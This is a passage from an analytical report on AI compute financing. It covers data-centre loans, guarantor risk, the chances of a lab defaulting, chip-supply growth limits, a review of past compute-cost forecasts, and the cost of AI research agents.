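Anthropic also needs buildings for these chips. It rents them from Fluidstack, a cloud company, which in turn rents them from developers at five sites. At each site, a separate project company borrowed money before construction began:

| Site | Capacity for computing equipment | Loan | Loan per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 megawatts | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
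| Barber Lake | 207 megawatts | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | 168 megawatts | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | 245 megawatts | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | 430 megawatts | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| All five | 1,428 megawatts | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

The loans come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site costs about $14 billion per gigawatt without the computing equipment. If these sites cost the same, lenders are paying for about three-quarters of the construction. Van Nieuwerburgh gives 70 to 80% as the usual range for this kind of lending.

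Google gains from these sites because they will hold its TPUs. It protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In exchange, Google received the right to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer.

Google's promise takes effect only when each building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the building. This may be one reason the loan pays 7.75%, more than the guaranteed chip debt, even though buildings last much longer than chips. The lenders also need the site to remain useful for a second generation of hardware, because Fluidstack's first lease runs for ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips.

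### Whether lenders can keep up

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Investors had arranged much of the money for Anthropic's build-out before its revenue took off, and they made similar deals with several developers. Broadcom (2026) says its new financing platform should support more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. Credit was still available in November, when SpaceX raised $32 billion of debt for chips, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

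The evidence is weaker for the much larger sums that would come next, because the guarantors profit from the sales they guarantee. Broadcom earns money when it sells the racks, while any losses on the guarantee would come years later. Those losses could reach $29 billion, so it has good reason to check Anthropic's finances. But it has a reason to accept risks that an independent guarantor would refuse, because it could lose the sale if it turned down the deal.

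A guarantor's credit also has limits. If Broadcom guaranteed 20 gigawatts on the same terms as the first deal, it could owe as much as $580 billion. The actual peak would be lower, because exposure on early leases shrinks as labs pay rent. Still, $580 billion is nearly three-quarters of the debt that the seven largest AI companies together expect to have on their balance sheets at the end of 2026. Lenders would then have to worry about Broadcom as well as the labs. A slump that stopped labs from paying would also reduce Broadcom's chip sales and the resale value of the racks, leaving Broadcom less able to honor its guarantees.

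The debt is also so new that investors don't yet know how well labs will keep paying in a downturn or what used TPU racks will sell for. By the end of 2026, they will have seen only a few months of rent. The original lenders passed roughly half of the $35 billion chip deal on to other investors, according to TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion*. Spreading the risk makes any one lender's loss smaller, but a lender who plans to sell a loan has less reason to examine it closely. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early research suggesting that mortgages on data centres are heading toward this weaker scrutiny.

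Anthropic is also a favourable test case because its revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026. OpenAI has heavy losses and must convince lenders that its sales, which stalled this autumn, will grow again.

So far, the strain has mostly affected weaker borrowers. Business Standard reports that some private lenders have become more selective about data-centre deals. Borrowing costs have risen significantly for companies with poorer credit, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech quoted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026). Epoch AI's conclusion therefore looks sound for labs with strong partners over the next year or so. It is much less certain for the small cloud companies that labs also depend on, or for a build-out several times as large.

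### Circular financing

Lenders judge a company partly by its sales and profits, which can be misleading when the company helps its customers pay. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and $6 billion in gross profit, although none of the money came from users of AI. In effect, it has traded the chips for shares in the lab. This is a good investment if the lab's customers eventually pay enough. Otherwise, the chip maker loses the $4 billion it spent making the chips, and its earlier sales will have made demand look stronger than it was.

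Hyperscalers and chip makers have invested more than $100 billion in labs and cloud start-ups, according to Barr. These investments are a small part of the investors' balance sheets but critical for the companies that receive them. They can also inflate the investors' profits. Ficenec reports that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain from the rise in Anthropic's value in the first quarter of 2026, more than half of its $30 billion net income.

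Circular financing is less of a worry when money also comes in from outside. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $7 billion more than its compute bill, so revenue could have covered the compute without new investment. OpenAI still needs investors' money to pay its bills, so its suppliers' sales depend more on the next funding round.

The Bank of England warned in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Business Standard reports that the Bank put hyperscalers' financial exposure at more than $4 trillion. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations at seven large companies, including over $1 trillion in leases that have not started and over $2 trillion in contracts and guarantees. These amounts are not directly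 comparable with ordinary debt, because they are maximums spread over many years and the companies would owe some of them only if someone else defaulted.

Some central bankers don't expect a crisis. Barr was "less concerned about direct losses" because the boom still involves limited debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. He worried more about hedge funds that have bought shares with borrowed money and might all have to sell at once. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, rated the risks to financial stability as moderate in January, but hyperscalers have borrowed a great deal since.

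### If a large lab stopped paying

Anthropic's published contracts make it possible to trace the effects of a default. If its sales collapsed in 2028, it would first spend its cash, cut research and drop the contracts it is free to leave. It would miss a payment only if those steps were not enough.

The company that owns the TPUs would have no income to repay its loan once the rent stopped. Broadcom would have to take over the lease or arrange a sale. It might struggle to find a buyer, because it customises these systems for frontier labs, and few other companies need so many at once. If the sale raised too little to repay the senior investors, Broadcom would have to make up the shortfall and the junior investors would lose everything. Broadcom would also lose future orders from one of its biggest customers.

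Fluidstack would stop receiving Anthropic's payments at about the same time. If it then failed to pay its own rent, Google would have to step in at the five data centres. Google could use the space itself, but both Google and Amazon would lose Anthropic's payments for cloud services and much of the value of their Anthropic shares. Both would still owe the money they had borrowed to build capacity for Anthropic, though their other businesses could probably carry the debt.

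Smaller cloud companies have no such protection. One that had borrowed against a contract with Anthropic could default within months, leaving its lenders with used chips. Several owners might then try to rent out or sell their chips at once, which would lower the value of the collateral behind other loans. Lenders would charge more for similar projects or turn them down, so even a financially healthy lab could be unable to find a lender for its next data centre.

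From there, the damage could spread beyond the AI industry. Insurers and high-yield bond funds may hold some of the riskier debt, and the largest American banks have about $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers, though most of that would not be lost if one lab failed. Falling share prices might do more harm, because people who feel poorer spend less and companies that can't raise money invest less.

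How far the trouble spread would depend on why the lab failed. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more compute and might take over its chips and buildings at good prices, leaving most lenders with small losses. If customers everywhere cut their spending on AI, Broadcom might have to pay out on several labs' leases while its own sales were falling, and Google would be left with data centres it no longer needed.

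## How long spending can outgrow the chip supply and the economy

Even if lenders stay willing and no lab defaults, labs can rent only the chips that manufacturers have made. The world's new AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold and OpenAI's threefold. The two labs have managed this by taking a larger share of the supply, which they can't do forever.

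### How much room the labs have left

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI, now SpaceXAI) together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, and systems for other work, such as choosing which ads and videos people see.

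These shares are rough because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were already running. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. About 16 million were in use if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's September estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million.

Suppose the five labs had exactly half. The time until they need all of it is:

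years = ln(1 ÷ share) ÷ ln(labs' growth ÷ growth of supply)

If the labs' demand for chips grows fourfold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, the labs will be using the entire supply in about a year and a half, in mid-2027. If their demand grows threefold a year, reaching that point will take nearly four years.

This calculation compares growth in spending with growth in computing power, but a dollar usually buys more compute each year. If rental prices fell in line with the 49% yearly gain in chips' performance per dollar, fourfold growth in spending would buy about six times as much compute, and the five labs could keep outgrowing the chip supply for only ten months. That correction is too large for 2026, when rental prices rose and Anthropic paid heavily for short-term capacity.

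It is safer to compare the labs' computing capacity with total capacity. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and in May Epoch AI expected roughly the same growth in 2026 for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fourfold a year is therefore a reasonable figure for those two, but growth at Google's and Meta's labs is much less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in use, and the other three labs had 20%. If those three keep their share, OpenAI and Anthropic can increase theirs to at most 80%. They will probably have to stop well before that, because Google and Meta need chips for their other businesses and many cloud customers have long contracts.

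| Labs and shares of world compute | Years from the end of 2025, at fourfold growth | At threefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs, from 50% to 100% | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, from 18% to 80% | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, from 18% to 50% | 2.2 | 5.6 |

At the recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep outgrowing the chip supply only until 2028 or early 2029. OpenAI's own plans imply a later date. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, and compute per watt keeps improving at the 2023–2025 rate, OpenAI's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year and its share would rise from 11% to about 20% by the end of 2027.

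The 2.5-fold figure also describes growth in quarterly chip sales, while the labs' share is measured against all chips in use. That total has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. If it kept tripling each year, two labs with a 20% share and fourfold annual growth would need nearly five years to reach 80%. But the total can't outgrow sales for long. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow to about 2.6-fold a year by 2027.

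Sales growth could slow too. Epoch AI sees some signs that it already has, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

### What growth would cost after that

Once the labs can't increase their share, they can maintain fourfold annual growth only if the whole industry builds much faster. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, capital expenditure would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year (4 ÷ 1.49). Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure to approach an annualized $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The table starts from 1% and holds world output constant.

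| Yearly growth in new compute | Yearly growth in capital expenditure | Share of world output after 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.7-fold | 7% | 19% | 52% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| 1.5-fold | none | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Fourfold annual growth in compute would quickly become impossible unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Even the present 2.5-fold annual growth would require spending equal to about 8% of today's world output after four years, or 6.5% of world output at that time if output grew 5% a year in nominal terms. These shares also depend on chips continuing to improve. If performance per dollar rose only 30% a year, the rate Epoch AI used in May, 2.5-fold growth would require almost 14% of today's output after four years.

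If capital expenditure stopped growing but chips kept improving at 49% a year, the world's total compute would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, before subtracting retired chips. Epoch AI therefore expects progress to slow in this case rather than stop suddenly.

Countries have put large shares of their output into new technology before. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI spending to reach an annualized $1.4 trillion, nearly 4% of the US economy, by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*. The bank also expects hyperscalers' investment in 2027 to be a larger share of GDP than investment in any technology boom since the railways of the late 19th century, according to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs*.

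The railway comparison shows that an economy can invest on this scale, but also that such investment can go wrong. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI as a contest in which the winner takes most of the market. In the model, each company invests more than is good for society because it hopes to win revenue that would otherwise go to a rival. The paper notes that canals, railways and the internet all went through booms and busts. An added difficulty for AI is that the owner of a chip may have only about five years to earn back its cost, whereas a railway line can serve for many decades.

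Goldman Sachs calculates that customers would eventually need to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers' investments to earn a satisfactory return. By comparison, worldwide sales of all software will come to about $1.5 trillion in 2026. The generative AI industry's annual revenue was about $175 billion in June 2026, according to an estimate by the research group Exponential View that You and Bye (2026) cite in *An update on AI’s most important number*. That revenue would have to grow nearly sixfold to reach $1 trillion.

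### Shortages that money can't quickly fix

If buyers ran out of money, chip rents would fall and chips would sit unsold. For most of 2026, rents and memory prices rose instead, which suggests that physical supply was a tighter limit than money. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint.

Memory looks especially tight. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging, rather than processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. The market research firm TrendForce expects the supply of server memory, including the fast memory in AI chips, to grow by only 27% in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%*, 2026). If AI chips kept their current share of this memory, a 2.5-fold increase in computing power would leave about half as much memory for each unit of computing power. TrendForce thinks cloud companies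 may put less memory in each system. They could also give AI chips a larger share of it.

In August, TrendForce forecast that the large cloud companies would spend 50% more in 2027, with memory's share of their capital expenditure rising from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027, they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. Memory makers would receive more than the entire increase, mostly through higher prices. By October, TrendForce had raised its growth forecast to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If memory's share were still 68%, that would leave about $51 for everything else, still less than the $53 in 2026. TrendForce's memory shares look high, since servers and networking made up only about 63% of the cost of a gigawatt in Epoch AI's May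 estimate. But even a smaller shift toward memory would mean that growth in spending overstates growth in compute.

Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, considers power the biggest constraint. ANI's *AI spending growth seen slowing sharply by 2028, marking shift towards software* reports that the bank expects data centres to be 57 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028, a shortfall of 30 to 40%. Developers can partly avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. ANI's *AI infrastructure struggling to keep pace with surging demand* reports estimates, cited by Goldman Sachs, that up to a third of future capacity could run entirely off the grid. This would ease the shortage at a higher cost, but it does little about local opposition, which Morgan Stanley says has delayed or cancelled $286 billion of American projects since 2025.

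Construction delays can lower spending and make demand look weaker than it is. In October, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capital expenditure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

More money can eventually relieve most of these shortages, but some take years to fix. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major chip factory upgrade takes about two years and that building a new leading-edge factory takes four to five. If spending rises faster than factories can expand, much of the extra money goes into higher prices.

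### When growth may slow

Most analysts expect growth in capital expenditure to slow sharply in 2028. The table shows yearly growth forecasts from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley (both September), UBS (July, reported in Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*), TrendForce (October, in Telecompaper) and JPMorgan (November, in Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*).

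| Forecaster | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Five hyperscalers | nearly 100% | 54% | 12% |
| Morgan Stanley | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | 93% | 61% | 14% |
| TrendForce | Nine cloud companies | 106% | 60% | no forecast |
| UBS | Hyperscalers | not reported | 25% | 6% |
| JPMorgan | AI industry | not reported | nearly 100% | roughly flat |

*算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) reports that the research firm Capital Economics predicts spending will fall by about 10% in 2028. The same article notes that Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres. Ohsung Kwon of the bank Wells Fargo expects investors to start thinking of 2027 as a possible peak year for spending, according to Mint.

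In its longer forecast, JPMorgan expects the industry to build 151 gigawatts for $7 trillion between 2027 and 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its forecast for 2027 alone, which implies that spending would plateau. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, new compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a more optimistic consensus, with hyperscalers' spending doubling from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030. At that pace, 19% a year, new compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year. A lab that had already taken all the compute it could from others would have to slow from fourfold growth to something near these rates.

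Recent forecasts of this spending have been far too low. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) put eight cloud companies' capital expenditure for 2026 at just over $520 billion. A year later, TrendForce's forecast was $957 billion, with ByteDance added to the group. Higher memory prices explain part of the increase, so the earlier forecast was probably less wrong about compute than about spending. Even so, the forecasters' agreement about 2028 is weak evidence, especially since they disagree widely about 2027.

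Epoch AI argues that lead times could cause a slowdown even if sales don't disappoint. Investors facing uncertain returns prefer to expand in steps and see how each one pays off before funding the next. Larger steps take longer to build, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about a year, so investors wait longer for results. On the trend at the time, a lab would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

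Investors have been less patient than this argument assumes, since they financed much of Anthropic's build-out before its revenue took off. SpaceXAI also built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But impatient investors can do much less to speed up the construction of a chip factory, so the argument is stronger for the world's total supply than for any single lab.

The slowdown might not come if AI makes the economy grow fast enough to pay for more chips. You and Bye point out that OpenAI and Anthropic increased their combined annualized revenue from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If that revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but they argue that within six years either revenue growth slows or AI transforms the economy, and that each further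 year of tripling makes the second outcome more likely.

Revenue growth since August points to a slowdown. By this autumn, the two labs' combined annualized revenue was about $130 billion, 24% more than three to four months earlier, a pace that roughly doubles revenue every year. If compute spending grew at the same pace and each dollar bought 49% more compute every year, their compute would roughly triple each year, still faster than the world's supply.

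## How earlier forecasts of unaffordable compute fared

Since at least 2018, when the largest AI experiment cost about $10 million, analysts have compared the growing cost of AI compute with the money available to pay for it. Most of their forecasts got the size or the date wrong, but not always in the same direction.

### The cost of a single training run

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years, or about tenfold a year. OpenAI expected cost to limit this growth eventually. It warned against being confident that the trend would stop soon, however, because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

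Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly than runs were growing, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time left was therefore:

years left = years per tenfold rise × log₁₀(spending ceiling ÷ current cost)

Carey started from a cost of $10 million per experiment and assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one, roughly the whole research budget of Amazon or Google. Spending could therefore rise 2,000-fold, which would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US output, as on the Manhattan Project, could afford $200 billion and sustain the trend for five to six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend it to ten years. Carey called these upper bounds and noted that Greg Brockman of OpenAI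 had told Congress to expect five more years of the trend.

The trend ended almost at once. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the largest run's compute less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million to train. Carey was right that tenfold growth couldn't last, but lack of money can't have been the main reason it stopped, because runs then cost about a two-thousandth of the ceiling for companies.

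A 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has held up better. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, with the cost then doubling about every two years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra started from how much companies could raise. The leading ones had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth about ten times that. If they could borrow up to half their value, they might spend hundreds of billions on a project by 2040, including $100 billion on the final training run.

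Cotra's spending path gives about $1.4 billion for 2026. Matsuoka assumes $1.5 billion, but Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data to put the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions. Cotra's figure was therefore about right or a few times too high. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also says Cotra's assumed growth in spending was close to the actual growth. Cotra's big mistake was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would rise 30% a year, when it rose about 200%. Over five years, that difference reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a further factor of about 65, so the forecast badly underestimated what the money would buy.

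Cotra became less confident about the $1 billion run after technology shares fell in 2022. That year, superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median forecast of only $35 million for the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Many of them multiplied current costs by a modest factor, arguing that training costs had been stable at about $10 million for years and that companies were cutting budgets. Hadshar found that the forecast was already too low in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which cost $40 million to train.

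*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the 2018 trend by assuming that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months, and priced it at Google's cloud rates. On these assumptions, the largest training run would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021. By October 2024 it would take a larger share of the economy than the Apollo programme did each year, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027. Chips would also run out, since by the end of 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

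Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend of elevenfold yearly growth in training compute would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They noted that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied. They were right about the trend, but their advice depended on what would replace it. They expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and urged governments to invest in researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on compute. But GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, and frontier training compute has continued to grow about fivefold a year, a slower rate that their argument did not show to be unaffordable.

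### The revenue gap

From 2023, the best-known warnings compared investment with sales. David Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*, warned in September 2023 that the industry was building too much capacity for its short-term needs. Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, assumed that every dollar spent on chips required another dollar to run them in a data centre, and that the companies using them needed a 50% margin. Antoine Buteau quotes the result, which was that each year's chip purchases would have to generate $200 billion of revenue over their lifetime. On these assumptions, that corresponds to $50 billion of chips:

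$50 billion × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $200 billion

Cahn estimated that revenue was $125 billion short of the amount required. By June 2024, investment had grown so much that Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question* put the required revenue at $600 billion, triple the earlier figure.

People often read that figure as yearly revenue. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's David Cahn* (2025), for example, reports that the industry remained far short of the $600 billion a year it needed. The original calculation requires $600 billion over the chips' lifetime, or only $120 billion a year if they last five years. Generative AI had passed that rate by June 2026, when its annualized revenue was about $175 billion, but chips bought in other years earned part of that money. Revenue has grown enormously since 2023, but so has the requirement. The industry now invests nearly $1 trillion a year, and by Cahn's rule each year's purchases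 would need to generate about $2 trillion over their lifetime, or $400 billion a year.

Cahn's warning about excess capacity looked good for two years, while H100 rents were falling, but then came the shortage of 2026.

In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain expected data-centre investment to exceed $500 billion a year by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*. Bain thought this would require $2 trillion of yearly revenue, or $4 for each dollar invested. Even on generous assumptions, it expected revenue of $1.2 trillion, which would leave the industry $800 billion short.

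A company can recover the cost of compute with a ratio lower than four to one. A company that invests the same amount every year eventually has yearly compute costs of about 1.4 times that amount, at the earlier price of $10.4 billion a year for a gigawatt that costs $38 billion to build. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue. If that share is sustainable, a company needs about $2.40 of revenue for each dollar of yearly investment.

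Investment has also reached almost $1 trillion a year, twice the level Bain expected by 2030. The table shows how fast revenue would have to grow through the end of 2030 under each assumption. It starts from revenue of $200 billion a year, which is June's $175 billion plus some of the labs' growth since then.

| Yearly investment | Revenue per dollar invested | Revenue needed | Yearly growth needed |
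|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (Bain) | $4.00 (Bain) | $2 trillion | 78% |
| $500 billion (Bain) | $2.40 | $1.2 trillion | 57% |
| $1 trillion (2026) | $4.00 (Bain) | $4 trillion | 111% |
| $1 trillion (2026) | $2.40 | $2.4 trillion | 86% |

With the lower ratio, Bain's revenue estimate would cover the investment it expects, eliminating the $800 billion gap. At today's level of investment, revenue would have to roughly double every year for four years. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing at about that pace now, but they would have to keep it up while becoming more than ten times as large. The table somewhat overstates the revenue needed, because some of the investment supports advertising and other businesses that earn their own money. If investment kept rising, more revenue would be needed than the table shows.

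Bain's spending figure of $500 billion a year also looks too low for its own forecast of 200 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. At $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would cost $6 trillion to $7.6 trillion, or 12 to 15 years of spending at that rate.

### Forecasts that were too high, and a score for revenue

Some forecasters expected training costs that have not appeared so far. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Amodei said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. In December 2024, the investor David Friedberg predicted that training one model would cost $100 billion in two or three years. All-In Predictions (2025), which tracks such claims, found no run near that cost a year later. His forecast runs to the end of 2027, but $100 billion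 is twice OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026.

Labs spent billions of dollars, but mostly on experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Forecasts of a single run's cost could therefore be far too high even though forecasts of total spending were too low. Some planned build-outs also shrank, such as Sam Altman's $1.4 trillion plan for OpenAI, though probably by less than the headline figures suggest.

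Revenue forecasts were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, projected only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies by the end of the year may prove too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic had reached about $130 billion this autumn.

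Optimists also underestimated spending. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (December 2025) gave a 75% chance that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure would exceed $500 billion in 2026, up from more than $400 billion in 2025. The hyperscalers spent $230 billion in the third quarter alone. The article also gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet their 2026 revenue goals, of $30 billion and $15 billion respectively. Anthropic earned more than twice its goal in nine months, and OpenAI is on course to beat its own.

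AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections as a sign of hype, but the gap probably arises because the two figures count partners' sales differently. OpenAI's later miss against its internal outlook is therefore better evidence of disappointing sales.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Carey's forecast and Lohn and Musser's both converted growth in computing operations into dollars. But the early growth had been unusually cheap. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier at the start of OpenAI's trend, trained for less than a week on two graphics cards, so researchers could use many times more chips before they needed a large budget. The measured growth rate also depended on which years and models analysts chose. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a later study that found a doubling time of ten months for the largest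 models, about three times as long as OpenAI's 3.4 months.

A forecast that started from dollar costs would have been more accurate. Lohn and Musser estimated that GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train. If costs had risen from there by 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues later measured, a frontier training run in 2026 would cost about $880 million. That is somewhat above Poleg's figure and below Matsuoka's. This calculation benefits from hindsight, because the 2.4-fold rate is based partly on models trained after 2022.

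Other forecasts assumed a fixed limit on spending. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that frontier runs would soon need cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which no start-up could raise. This claim supported the case for a joint project led by the US and its allies. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has raised more than $220 billion. Belfield was right that start-ups would need partnerships with technology giants, but those partnerships greatly loosened the limit on spending. Investors provide more money when they expect more profit, which is why Cotra's method of asking how much a company could borrow worked better than multiplying its current budget.

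The revenue-gap calculations are easy to misuse because they compare investment with revenue at one moment. Cahn's $125 billion gap described 2023 reasonably well, but it couldn't show whether sales would catch up. Investment also grew, so sales large enough to close the 2023 gap would have been far too small to cover the chips bought in 2026.

### Why the next warning could still be right

The number of failed forecasts is poor evidence about whether the next one will fail. A boom can outlast any number of warnings and still end, and only the last warning before the end can come true. The list of failures would therefore look much the same a month before a crash as in the middle of a long expansion.

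The failed forecasts also share sources, so one mistaken assumption can appear in the record several times. Carey's paper and Lohn and Musser's both used OpenAI's trend. A team of superforecasters cited Carey, and Epoch AI cited both papers when it argued that compute couldn't outgrow chip improvements by a wide margin for many years.

Spending also has much less room to grow than it did in 2018, when the cost of the largest experiment could rise 20,000-fold before it reached 1% of US output. AI investment is now almost 1% of world output, so a tenfold rise would take it to nearly 10%. The hyperscalers can no longer pay for expansion from their own cash flow.

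Slower growth also makes the timing harder to predict. In Carey's calculation, a spending ceiling ten times as high delayed the end of the trend by only 1.1 to 1.4 years. If AI investment now grows 1.7-fold a year, the same change delays it by more than four years. So a forecast made today depends heavily on how much investors and governments will ultimately spend, which earlier forecasters found especially hard to judge.

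## What an automated researcher costs compared with a human one

The earlier forecasts covered the cost of training runs and data centres. Labs now also pay to run research agents, and OpenAI has published detailed figures on how much its own staff use them. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), values this use at list prices, meaning what an outside customer would pay for the same work. OpenAI's November report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), adds figures for October, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures.

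| 2026 | Daily agent use, median researcher | Daily agent use, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | more than $600 | more than $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

This fits the trend Emberson (2026) measured for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The amount of work may have grown even faster than the dollar figures, because token prices have fallen. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites a market index in which a million tokens cost over $2 in June and 99 cents in early September.

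In October, OpenAI counted 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May. At eight hours per workday, that is about 46 hours, or nearly two agents running day and night per researcher. Peak use was much higher, with more than two-thirds of researchers running at least four agents at once in mid-October and over 10% running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

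### A yearly bill for 1,000 researchers

The simplest estimate for a research organisation of 1,000 people multiplies the median by the number of people and by 250 working days:

$2,400 × 1,000 × 250 = $600 million a year

This is too low, because a median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users spend. The top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day each, and the next 40% used at least $2,400. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be at least $3,260. A more realistic assumption is that use follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern in which a few people use far more than the rest. The lognormal curve that matches both of OpenAI's figures has an average of about $11,400 a day.

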